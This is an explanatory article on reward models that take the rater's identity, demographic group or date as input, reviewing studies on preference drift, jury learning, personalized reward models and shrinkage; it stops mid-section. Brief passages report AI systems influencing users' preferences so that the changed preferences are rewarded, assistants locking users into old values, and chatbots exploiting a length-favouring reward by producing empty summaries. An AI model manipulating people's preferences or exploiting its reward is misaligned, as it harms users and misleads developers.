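# Reward models conditioned on the rater or the date: can they correct for preference labels that change over time?

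## What problem are these reward models meant to solve?

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score a chatbot's responses to prompts. Developers use one because nobody can read every response a chatbot produces during training. People judge a sample of responses, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then adjust the chatbot until its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people who judge are called raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers). A rater usually reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response, and this choice is called a preference label.

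Collecting enough labels takes time. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for its chat model Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last held 249,356, an increase that *Llama 2* (2023) attributes partly to new annotators joining and partly to existing ones getting faster. Other collections run for a year or more. During that time, the group of raters may change, and those who stay may change their minds. Some researchers therefore also give the reward model the rater's identity, the rater's demographic group, or the date of the label as input.

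### From a comparison to a score

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have had a headache for three days and asks whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. A cautious answer only advises them to ring a pharmacist or doctor. A direct answer says that most adults can, gives the usual doses and lists the people who should not. Sensible raters would disagree about which is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such choices as ground truth, like the answers to mathematics problems, because reasonable raters disagree and some will reward a confident answer that is wrong.

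Most reward models turn picks into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the cautious answer, y₂ for the direct one and r(x, y) for the reward. The model assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer one point ahead has a 73% chance, and one two points ahead has an 88% chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward leaves these chances the same.

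The developer trains the reward model to make the raters' observed picks as likely as possible. The loss for each label is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the rater picked and y⁻ is the other one. The loss is about 0.13 if the picked response scores two points higher than the other. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two rewards toward each other. When 60 raters in 100 pick the cautious headache answer, the loss on that pair is lowest when that answer scores log(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher than the other, which is the 60% share expressed as log-odds.

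### One reward for every rater and every date

The function r(x, y) takes only a prompt and a response. Leaving out the rater and the date amounts to assuming that preferences don't vary between raters or change over time.

One assumption is that raters are interchangeable. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice, in which developers merge the labels of different annotators, for instance by majority vote, and fit a single reward to the result. The other is the stationarity assumption, which is that for the same prompt and the same two responses, the labels have the same distribution on every collection date. Labels that break it are non-stationary. The prompt and responses have to be the same because changing them can also change the labels. In Meta's later batches, for example, annotators called far more pairs "negligibly better"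 or unsure, but by then the company was drawing responses from better versions of the chatbot, and two good answers are hard to tell apart. Because the responses had changed, the shift in labels isn't evidence that the annotators' judgement changed.

The first assumption is often false. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual labels from two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. After setting aside ties and mild differences, they found opposed preferences in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They read samples by hand and traced more than 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to two readings. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. In one example, which is close to the headache question, a user asks for acceptable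 ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other lists some.

Standard reward models barely reflected these splits. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on majority labels, it favoured one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed. Training on every individual label made the model less confident overall, but its confidence was still similar on divided pairs and the rest. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to give everyone the answer that one side preferred.

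The Bradley-Terry formula can't distinguish between a group in which each rater prefers the cautious response 60% of the time and one in which six raters in ten always prefer it and the other four never do. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states that the formula follows if an annotator's personal leaning between two responses is a random quantity with the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. A rater who always wants caution on health questions violates this assumption, and a single r(x, y) can only account for that rater's labels as noise.

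Dates run into the same difficulty. Say that 80% of raters pick the cautious headache answer in January and 40% in December, with equally many labels from each month. The pooled share is 60%, the best gap is again 0.41, and the fitted model is identical to the one for a share that had sat at 60% all year. It is wrong about January and wrong about December. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, describe the result in general terms: methods that ignore the shift view it as noise and give outdated labels the same weight as fresh ones. (The same weight per label, that is. Meta's last three batches hold 45% of its comparisons, so a pooled model can lean toward recent dates by accident.)

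Pooling can still work tolerably well. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reward models for commercial chatbots that were retrained on successive dated batches. Training on each new batch improved accuracy on that batch but brought no significant gain on older ones, and the developers saw no sign that the batches conflicted. They attribute this to annotation guidelines that they hardly changed. The raters who follow those guidelines can still change, however.

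### Two ways for the labels to move

Keep the headache prompt and its two answers fixed. Let p_t(u) be the probability that rater u picks the cautious answer at date t, and let π_t(u) be the fraction of that date's labels that come from rater u. The expected share of labels for the cautious answer is then a sum over raters:

P_t = Σ_u π_t(u) · p_t(u)

Either π_t or p_t on the right-hand side can change. Population change is a change in π_t. For example, if a labelling contractor replaces half its staff with retired nurses who favour caution, P_t rises even though nobody judges differently from before. Value change is a change in p_t, as when the old staff stay on, read about people who treated a serious illness with painkillers, and grow more cautious themselves. If both happen together, a numerical decomposition is needed to work out how much each contributed to the shift. Son and colleagues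 name both a different audience and changed views as causes of what they call preference drift, and their method treats the two in the same way.

Because p_t(u) is a probability, a rater who picks the cautious answer on Monday and the direct one on Thursday may simply have had p_t(u) near one half on both days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how common such reversals are in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, twice each. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, more often on the harder comparisons. Some of this was probably real change, because models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. But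 that correlation was weak (−0.12), and much of the rest may be fatigue or indecision.

A developer who watches only P_t can miss both kinds of movement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early project of this type, retrained its reward models on all the labels collected so far and raised a concern about "labeler drift", which could come from new hires or from existing labellers whose criteria shifted with practice. As a check, most batches included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries written by people. The share preferring one over the other stayed roughly constant, which is some reassurance. But the share can also stay constant when opposite changes cancel out, and this check on overall summary quality would miss a shift in taste that didn't affect how the two sources compared.

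The largest field evidence shows both kinds of movement, though it identifies voters only by network address. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among returning voters, each compared with their own earlier votes, it rose by 1.90 points a month, which is value change if each network address stands for one person. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so the changing pool of voters also raised the share.

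Bradley–Terry reward models, however, learn from choices between two answers, not from "both are bad" votes. Among voters who picked a winner, Chen and colleagues found no trend through 2024 in how often they picked the stronger model. That result pools many pairs, so it can hide opposite shifts, and it doesn't measure whether people want caution or directness. Pairwise labels may still change over time, but the case for correcting them by date is weaker than the case for correcting ratings of whether an answer is good enough.

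### Why the cause matters

The two kinds of change call for different responses even when they move P_t by the same amount. If the nurses arrived because of the contractor's hiring, their arrival is no evidence about what the chatbot's users want. The developer may then try to restore the intended mix of raters, by recruiting differently or by giving some labels more weight. (If nurses have also become the main users, the new mix may be the better one.)

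Value change is harder to handle, because the people whose judgement the developer wanted now judge differently. Keswani and colleagues argue that alignment should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but they concede that even a long record of choices rarely shows which kind of change occurred. A later preference is also not always the better one to follow. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the case of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. They also point out that an AI system may itself have caused the change, in which case following the new preference rewards that influence. They compared eight formal rules for deciding which preferences should count (past, present or future), and each rule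 either permitted influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious to be useful.

Refusing to follow changes in people's preferences also carries a risk. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated people whose assistants keep a running model of their values and pull them back toward it. When social conditions shifted and the pull stayed strong, the simulated people were slow to adapt. They call this outcome value lock-in. The simulation used assumed forces and no human data, so it shows how lock-in could arise but not how likely it is. A developer can instead aim at what people would want if they knew more, but must still choose whether to follow changes, since informed preferences can change too, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues.

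### Three extra inputs

The proposed remedies add an argument to the reward function. A rater-conditioned model, r(x, y, u), takes the individual rater u or a representation of that rater. A group-conditioned model, r(x, y, g), takes the rater's demographic group g. A time-conditioned model either takes the date t as an input, r(x, y, t), or uses it to weight labels in training. The Dynamic Bradley–Terry model that Son and colleagues adopt takes the date as an input.

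*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, restates a result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ and the dataset holds only anonymous pairwise picks, no finite amount of data can identify the hidden mix of preferences behind them. This is a good reason to record the rater's name or group, or the date, when the labels are collected, since the picks don't contain that information.

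Pooling all the labels keeps every comparison but averages preferences across raters and dates. Discarding old labels brings that average up to date but shrinks the dataset, and the average still depends on which raters produced the remaining labels.

The benefit of giving a reward model the rater's name, the rater's group or the date depends partly on whether that information can show if different people did the rating or the same people changed their values. It also depends on which rater, group or date the developer chooses when the model scores an answer for a user the developer knows nothing about.

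## How does a model take a rater's identity as an input?

In a preference dataset, a rater's identity is usually just a code, such as "rater 17". The code contains no information about what the rater likes, so a model can only use it to look up something it learned from that rater's earlier labels. Depending on the design, this can be an entire model, one layer of a model, or a list of as few as two numbers. Giving each rater a larger part of the model makes it easier to represent unusual preferences, but training that part takes more labels from the rater.

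### A separate model for each rater

The simplest design trains a separate model on each rater's labels. If six of ten raters always prefer the cautious answer to the headache question and the other four never do, a pooled reward model scores that answer 0.41 points higher than the alternative for everyone. Ten separate models would score it far higher for the six and far lower for the four, which is right for all ten. But the model for a rater who has labelled 50 comparisons learns from only those 50, even if other raters have labelled thousands that could have helped it recognize accurate medical advice.

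Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested this design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators labelled as hate speech or not. Each post had about three labels, and each annotator labelled about 4,800 posts on average. They started from BERT, a pretrained language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and fine-tuned 18 copies of it, one on each annotator's labels. The prediction for a new post was the majority vote of the 18 copies. Judging one text is a different task from comparing two responses, but the question of what raters should share is the same.

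Training a separate copy of the model for each of the 18 annotators predicted the majority label less accurately than training one model directly on majority labels. The copies had an F1 score of 53.5, compared with 57.3 for the single model. A model gets a high F1 score only if it flags most of the hateful posts and few of the others. The copies probably did worse because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a good one. Training them also took 158 minutes instead of about 20, and a dataset with thousands of raters would need thousands of copies.

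Separate models for each rater do better when there are few raters and many labels. Dong and colleagues found them a strong baseline for reward modelling, but they tested on datasets with only five to eight raters and thousands of labels from each.

### A shared encoder with one output layer per rater

The next design uses a single copy of BERT and gives each annotator a separate final layer, which turns the 768 numbers into a yes or no. When annotator 3 labels a post, training adjusts the shared BERT and annotator 3's layer but does not change the other 17 annotators' layers, so every label helps train the shared BERT. Each annotator's layer has about 1,500 numbers to learn, compared with roughly 110 million in a full copy of BERT.

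Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues reached an F1 score of 59.5 on majority labels with this design, compared with 57.3 for the single model. On individual annotators' labels, the design scored 63.2, compared with 60.9 for the separate copies. It took 22 minutes to train.

Modelling individual annotators can help to predict the majority label because that label depended partly on which annotators happened to see the post. About three of the 18 labelled each post, so two posts containing the same insult could get opposite majority labels. A model trained on majority labels has to treat that difference as noise, whereas a model with a layer for each annotator can attribute it to the annotators.

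The 2.2-point gain over the single model isn't strong evidence for per-rater layers, because two nearly equivalent designs differed by more than that. The researchers also tried one final layer with 18 outputs, which can compute the same functions as 18 small layers, and it scored 56.9, which is 2.6 points lower than the small layers scored.

Each annotator's layer still needs a good number of labels from that annotator. The researchers repeated the test on Reddit comments that 82 annotators had labelled for six emotions. Of these annotators, 29 had contributed fewer than 1,000 training labels, and six fewer than 100. The emotions were also rare (annotators marked fear in 1.6% of comments on average), so some layers had no positive examples to learn from. The per-annotator design beat the single model on two of the six emotions. After the researchers dropped the 29 annotators with the fewest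 labels, it beat the single model on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

Having one output per annotator is more clearly useful for showing where people disagree, which the pooled reward models of Zhang and colleagues barely did. A developer can look at how the predicted votes split. On the Gab posts, that split tracked the real disagreement between annotators better than the single model's confidence did. The variance of the predicted votes, which can't exceed 0.25, also helped flag errors. It averaged 0.049 when the predicted majority was right and 0.170 when it was wrong.

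Raters can also share an output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree with each other and models each cluster instead of each person. It reports better predictions than both majority-label training and individual models, and the method needs only one model per cluster. However, a rater who disagrees with the rest of their cluster is still outvoted, though within a smaller group.

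### The identity as text, or as a learned vector

Raters can share the whole network if the rater's identity is part of the input. The simplest way is to put the rater's code before the prompt, so that the input is something like "rater 17" followed by the question about headaches. This doesn't change the model's structure, but the model must learn during training that the code predicts which answer will win.

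Dong and colleagues put rater codes in the prompt and trained a reward model on a synthetic dataset in which six simulated raters disagreed about almost every pair. The model failed to learn the raters' separate preferences, even with extra training data. They attribute the failure to the sharp disagreement, which is a serious weakness because sharp disagreement is the main reason to include the rater's identity. A language model also splits codes into fragments, so it may treat "rater 17" and "rater 171" as similar even if the two people have nothing in common.

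The alternative is a learned vector, often called an embedding. The model has a table with one row of numbers for each rater. The numbers start random or at zero, and training adjusts a rater's row when the model mispredicts one of that rater's labels. If two raters usually agree, training adjusts their rows in similar ways, and the rows become similar. What the model learns from one rater then improves its predictions for the other. Film recommendation services have long used this method to predict how someone will rate a film they haven't seen.

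An ordinary table of this kind has one row per rater and no column for the date. If a rater preferred direct answers in January and cautious ones in December, that rater's row ends up as a compromise between the two.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses rater vectors to let a developer decide whose judgement a classifier follows. In ordinary training, each rater's share of the labels, π(u), depends on how raters were hired and scheduled. Jury learning predicts each rater's judgement separately and lets the developer set π. If a contractor has replaced half its staff with retired nurses, the developer could still give nurses the weight they had before, as long as the dataset records who is a nurse.

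The application was toxicity detection, using 107,620 social media comments, each labeled by five people from a pool of 17,280. Each rater scored at least 20 comments on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) and reported their gender, race, age, education and political affiliation, whether they were a parent, and whether religion was important to them. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

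Twenty labels are far too few to train a separate layer for each rater, so the model shares as many parameters as it can across raters. BERTweet, a relative of BERT pretrained on English tweets, turns the comment into a vector. The model then uses the rater's code to look up a second vector, and the rater's groups to look up further ones. The group vectors are trained on labels from everyone in the group, so the rater's own vector only has to capture how that person differs from others in the same groups.

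The model joins these vectors end to end and passes them to a Deep and Cross Network, a design from recommender systems. Its cross layers multiply parts of the joined vector by each other, which lets the model represent combinations, such as a certain rater minding insults about religion but not swearing. Its deep layers are ordinary neural-network layers, which can pick up less regular patterns. The output is a single number, the predicted score from this rater for this comment.

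Film services usually predict ratings for films that other people have already rated, but here every comment is new, so the model has to work from the text alone. Gordon and colleagues therefore trained BERTweet together with the rest of the network for two passes through the data. They then froze BERTweet, because models of this type soon begin to memorise their training examples, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

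#### From predicted scores to a verdict

The developer describes the jury as a set of seats, twelve by default, and can specify one attribute for a seat, such as a woman, or several, such as a Black woman with conservative views. Given a new comment, the system predicts every rater's score, randomly draws raters who fit the seats, and averages their scores. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the experiments, and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. If the labels are categories instead of scores, each jury decides by majority vote.

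Repeating the draw limits the effect of a few badly misjudged raters, because only the juries they sit on are affected and the median mostly ignores those juries. The median doesn't correct an error that the model makes about most raters. The spread of results also shows how much depends on the draw. For example, 85 juries out of 100 might find a comment toxic while 15 don't. The system refuses a seat description that too few raters fit, because it would have to draw the same people repeatedly.

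A jury's composition may depend on the comment. In one example of such a conditional jury, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women if a tweet contains the hashtag #metoo, or to Black raters if it contains #blm. A reward model could similarly use a jury with more nurses for medical questions.

A developer can also ask how different the jury would have to be to reach the opposite verdict. Let p_k be the number of seats that group k holds and s_k the score the model predicts for that group. The counterfactual jury p* is the one that minimises

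Σ_k (p_k − p*_k)²

while filling the same number of seats and moving the average score across the threshold of 1. Suppose six seats belong to a group with a predicted score of 0.5 and six to a group with a predicted score of 1.3. The average is 0.9, so the comment is not toxic. Moving one seat to the stricter group raises the average to 0.97, and moving two raises it to 1.03. The smallest change that reverses the verdict is therefore two seats. If a verdict flips that easily, it depends heavily on who sits on the jury, and the developer had better have a reason for the composition.

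#### How accurate the predicted jurors were

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments with 24,545 labels. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Information about the rater | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| None (one prediction per comment) | 0.90 |
| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and individual identity | 0.61 |

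Groups account for 0.09 of the improvement, and adding the identity accounts for another 0.20. On these data, then, knowing who the rater was helped about twice as much again as knowing only the rater's groups. (How far group information helps in general is disputed.)

Adding rater information reduced error most for the raters on whom the pooled model had the highest error. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

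About 550 comments had labels from ten people each. The researchers treated each group of ten as a jury and compared the average of their real scores with the average of their predicted scores. The error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the model with no rater information. Rater identity helps here because an average over ten people still depends a good deal on which ten they are. The advantage should shrink when the average is over thousands of raters.

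An error of 0.27 is good, but if the model's errors for the ten raters had been independent, averaging would have reduced an individual error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The comparison is rough, since comments with ten labels may not be typical, but it suggests that the model's errors on a comment tend to go in the same direction for many raters, and resampling the jury can't correct these shared errors.

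All these figures are for new comments, but every rater in the test had labels in the training data, so they don't measure how well the model would predict a new rater's labels.

#### What moderators did with it

To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, most from the chat platform Discord, to each fill a twelve-seat jury for an imaginary social media site. The moderators could specify jurors' race, gender and political affiliation. The analysis covers 16 of the juries because two moderators had used the option "other" to mean "anyone".

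The juries gave non-White people 2.9 times and non-binary people 31.5 times the representation they had among the dataset's raters, who were 74% White. Most moderators said they wanted a diverse jury, and ten of them gave extra seats to the groups that the sample comments attacked. The model with no rater information predicted these jurors' ratings poorly, with an error of 1.05, and jury learning reduced the error to 0.62.

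On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversed comments were more divisive, since pairs of raters had disagreed about 46.4% of them, against 37.2% of the rest. But the two models also differ in architecture, so some decisions may have flipped because one model predicts better, rather than because the juries reflect different views. Separating these effects would require running the same jury model with seats in the proportions of the original dataset. The study also did not test whether a real community would prefer the new decisions.

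Jury learning also isn't a reward model. It predicts a score for a single comment, and the study didn't use those scores to train a chatbot. Such training pushes a chatbot toward high-scoring responses, including odd ones unlike anything the raters saw, while a toxicity classifier mostly scores comments like those in its training data. The developer also still has to choose the makeup of the jury, which is hard without knowing who the users will be.

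### A reward model with a generic user

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model a learned vector for each rater u, e_u = e₀ + o_u, where e₀ is shared by all raters and the offset o_u is specific to that rater. The model can put e_u in front of the text as if it were a few extra words, which is called a soft prompt. It can also use e_u as its final layer, so that the reward is the inner product of e_u with the model's representation of the prompt and response.

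They also define a generic user, u₀, who has no offset and whose vector is simply e₀. For a label in which rater u preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss of their Personalized RM (RM stands for reward model) is

−α log σ(r(x, y⁺, u) − r(x, y⁻, u)) − (1 − α) log σ(r(x, y⁺, u₀) − r(x, y⁻, u₀)).

Training uses each label twice, with weights α and 1 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. The part weighted by α trains the model to predict what this particular rater prefers. The part weighted by 1 − α hides the rater's identity and trains the generic user to predict the same pick, as in an ordinary pooled reward model. At α = 0, training affects only the generic user.

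In the headache example, the model scores the cautious answer 0.41 points higher for the generic user, just as the pooled model does. Suppose it already scores the direct answer two points higher for one of the four raters who always want that answer. When this rater picks the direct answer again, the loss is 0.13 for the rater and 0.92 for the generic user. Training can't remove the generic user's loss, because lowering it would raise the loss on the six cautious raters' labels, but this trade-off doesn't constrain the rater's own offset.

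Li and colleagues tested the idea with direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model but still implies a reward for each response. From a dataset of Reddit post summaries, they kept the ten workers who had labelled the most and replaced their real picks with simulated ones. Seven of the simulated workers always preferred the longer summary, and three the shorter. The table shows how often the implied reward ranked the right summary higher.

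| Training | All ten workers | Prefer longer | Prefer shorter | Workers absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater information | 58.9% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| Both terms (α = 0.5) | 91.0% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| Rater's term only (α = 1) | 93.5% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 54.9% |

Rater information helped most for the minority of workers who preferred short summaries, because without it the model was wrong about three times in four for them. Results with 40 workers instead of ten were similar.

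The vectors made no difference for workers absent from training, and 55% accuracy is low even for a model with no information about the worker. Always choosing the longer summary would have been right for 64% of these comparisons, because 64% came from workers who preferred long summaries.

When Li and colleagues left out the generic term, accuracy on absent workers fluctuated wildly during training, although the term's effect looks small in the last column. The formula for the vectors suggests why. Adding any amount to e₀ and subtracting it from every offset leaves each known rater's vector unchanged, so the rater's term alone does not determine e₀. The generic term constrains e₀ by making it predict labels by itself. Including e₀ in the vectors also helps known raters. Without it, accuracy on them was 88.9% instead of 91.0% and rose more slowly during training.

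The chatbots trained in this experiment show a risk of following an individual too closely. For the three workers who always preferred the shorter summary, the trained model produced empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as a success, since a reward that always favours shorter text is highest for no text at all, and the training data contained no empty summaries. But a real person who always picks the shorter of two summaries almost certainly still wants a summary. Pooling these workers' labels with those of people who like longer summaries would have hidden the problem. When a rater has their own reward, fewer people's labels counteract such an extreme preference.

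The simulated workers were also perfectly consistent, unlike the people whom Keswani and colleagues asked the same questions twice. Li and colleagues tested real preferences with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. They compared chatbots trained with and without rater vectors, and gave both kinds the users' written descriptions of themselves. GPT-4o, playing each user, judged 76 responses for 20 users, and the chatbot with an individual vector for each rater won or tied 64% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the judge was a language model and a tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good chatbots could both score above 50%.

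### Shrinkage for raters with few labels

None of these designs automatically gives the right amount of trust to a rater with few labels. A rater who liked all five responses they rated may be generous, or may have seen five good responses. Statisticians handle this with shrinkage, which moves each rater's estimate toward the average of all raters, and moves it further when the rater has given fewer labels.

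Suppose that raters' true values differ from the population mean with variance τ², and that each label adds noise with variance σ². The average of n labels from one rater then has a noise variance of σ²/n. The best weight to put on the rater's own estimate is

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²),

and the remaining 1 − w goes to the population mean. The weight depends only on n and on the ratio τ²/σ², which compares how much raters really differ with how noisy their labels are. If the ratio is 0.05, the weight is 0.20 for a rater with 5 labels, 0.50 with 20 and 0.83 with 100. Say the average rater gives responses 60 points out of 100 and one rater's own average is 80. The shrunken estimate for that rater is 64 after 5 labels, 70 after 20 and about 77 after 100.

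Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this to reward models. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical Bayes" means that τ² comes from the data. The method measures how much the raters' separate estimates vary and subtracts the variation that noise alone would produce. It leaves the reward model as it is and converts its reward r into a predicted rating for each rater u:

rating = a_u · r + b_u.

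PEBS gives each rater two parameters of their own, fewer than any of the designs above. The offset b_u is high for raters who give generous scores, and the slope a_u is high for raters who use more of the scale. PEBS fits both to each rater's past ratings and then shrinks them toward the population values.

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM participants, who had each rated between 6 and 144 responses from 0 to 100. With one offset and slope for everybody, the typical error (the root mean square error) was 25.52 points. PEBS reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% lower. Fitting each rater's offset and slope without shrinkage reduced it to 23.73, so most of the gain came from treating raters separately. On PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%.

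The PRISM figures also show how much raters differ in their use of the scale. For the offset, the fitted variances imply a ratio τ²/σ² of about 0.21, so a rater's own estimate gets half the weight after only five labels, not 20. PEBS beat the population values with five or more ratings but did worse with about three. Unshrunken fits needed 20 ratings to break even.

The gain shrinks under harder tests. It was 7.55% when Raj fitted the numbers to earlier ratings and predicted the latest fifth, and 5.88% when he held out entire conversations. The first result suggests that people's use of the scale was fairly stable over the period of the data. A method that learns a set of typical users reached 8.13% on held-out conversations, but it needs extra computation for each prediction.

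#### Why a better rating need not mean a better choice

If a_u is positive, PEBS can't change which response a rater is predicted to prefer, because a response with a higher reward also gets a higher predicted rating. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where the share of pairs in the right order was 68.34% both before and after the correction. Even for the rater who always wants the direct answer about ibuprofen, PEBS would put the cautious answer first if the underlying reward model does.

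The offset b_u cancels out when one rater compares two responses, because it is the same for both. But it accounts for most of the gain on PRISM, where correcting the offset alone reduced the error by 7.46% and correcting the slope alone reduced it by 0.74%. Much of the 8.58% therefore reflects how generously people score, which matters for ratings but not for a choice between two answers. On PluriHarms, either correction alone increased the error, and only the two together reduced it.

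Raj's other results mostly fit this reading. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out PRISM pairs fell by 5.7%, but the loss on the median pair barely changed, and a minority of raters accounted for the improvement. On MultiPref, whose annotators compared responses on a five-point scale, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%, although a formula that had closely predicted the gains on other datasets forecast 18%. Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel PRISM pairs and trained new chatbots on them, which raised pair accuracy by about 9 points for one model and 13 for another. But relabelling changes the training data, so these gains come from a different procedure.

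Shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It does the most harm to raters who really are unusual and have given few labels, because the method can't distinguish them from ordinary raters with noisy data. If a minority group is underrepresented among the raters, or its members label less, shrinkage pulls the estimates of their views toward the majority's. Raj recommends checking the results for such raters separately wherever their views matter to the decision. Shrinking toward the mean of the rater's group instead of the whole population might reduce this harm, but in PRISM six demographic attributes explained very little of how raters used the scale.

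### Raters with no entry

All these designs look up the rater, and a person absent from training has no model, output layer or row in the table of vectors. A new code in the prompt is text that the reward model has not been trained to associate with any preference. In the shrinkage formula, n = 0 gives a weight of zero, so the newcomer gets the population mean. The generic user of Li and colleagues is a more deliberate fallback, but for workers absent from training it was no more accurate than a model with no rater information.

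When a contractor brings in new raters, such as retired nurses, the model has no information about any of them individually until they have labelled enough to get their own entries. Most chatbot users will never get one, because they will never label anything for the developer. Other models are therefore designed to infer a newcomer's preferences from a few examples. The model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns features that many people's preferences share, then estimates how much each feature matters to the new person.

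## How much does a rater's demographic group tell the model?

A newly hired rater has no labels yet, but may have given their age, gender and education on a form. A group-conditioned model, r(x, y, g), uses this information. If people over 50 tend to judge alike, the model can apply what it learned from earlier raters over 50 to a new rater in that age group. Sharing labels within a group, as jury learning does, could also help the model predict the judgements of existing raters who have labelled little.

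### Differences between group averages

Demographic groups differ on average, at least on some questions. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 online workers pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different kinds of people, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. The workers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. The researchers picked 1,500 pairs that had divided earlier raters. Each worker judged 20 pairs, and at least ten workers judged each pair.

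Raters who stopped at high school had 0.79 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment, compared with raters who had a bachelor's degree. If 30% of the graduates' answers accepted unequal treatment, for example, about 25% of the high-school group's would. Independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats, and raters aged 38 or over had 0.85 times the odds of younger ones. The paper's text describes the age difference the other way round, but its figures imply that older raters were more likely to want equal treatment. The differences by gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity were not statistically significant.

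These gaps are modest, and most of them are smaller than the effect of the comments' subject. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.68 times as high when a pair of comments differed by gender as when it differed by race.

Lerner and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each group's labels. If group membership strongly shaped the answers, the classifier trained on a group's own labels should predict that group's answers better than the other classifiers do. The table gives the results for race as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

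| Labels used for training | Tested on non-White raters | Tested on White raters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White raters | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White raters | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| All raters | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The classifier trained on White raters' labels did better than the other classifier on both groups. Across gender, race, age and politics, a group's own classifier beat those of the other groups in its category for only three of the nine groups, once by 0.1 points. Some groups were easier to predict, whichever labels the classifier had learned from. Lerner and colleagues suggest that the amount of data and the disagreement within each group may explain this. The comparison is an indirect test of the groups' own preferences, because the classifiers learned from people's guesses about what the average American would answer, which were all that most of the older data contained.

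A vote among the group classifiers was significantly more accurate than a single classifier trained on all the labels for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly less accurate for none. Lerner and colleagues attribute this to the vote giving each group equal weight. But several models voting together often beat a single model anyway, and the vote also helped groups with plenty of data, such as White Democratic women aged 38 or over. A fairer comparison would be with a vote among the same number of classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the raters.

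### The ecological fallacy

White raters may be more likely, on average, to label African-American English as toxic, but a particular White rater may not be. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing a rater's demographic group still helps to predict that rater's labels.

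They started from the design of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, in which all raters share an encoder and each rater has their own final layer. They added a layer for each group between the encoder and the final layers. A prediction for a woman passes through the layer for women and then through her own. Both layers are linear, so together they can't represent any pattern that her own layer couldn't represent alone. The group layer can therefore help only by letting one woman's labels improve the predictions for other women.

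Each group layer also adds about 590,000 parameters, which might change the accuracy even if the groups were uninformative. The researchers therefore trained another version in which they assigned raters at random to groups of the same sizes. If the real groups carry useful information, the version trained on them should be more accurate than the one trained on random groups.

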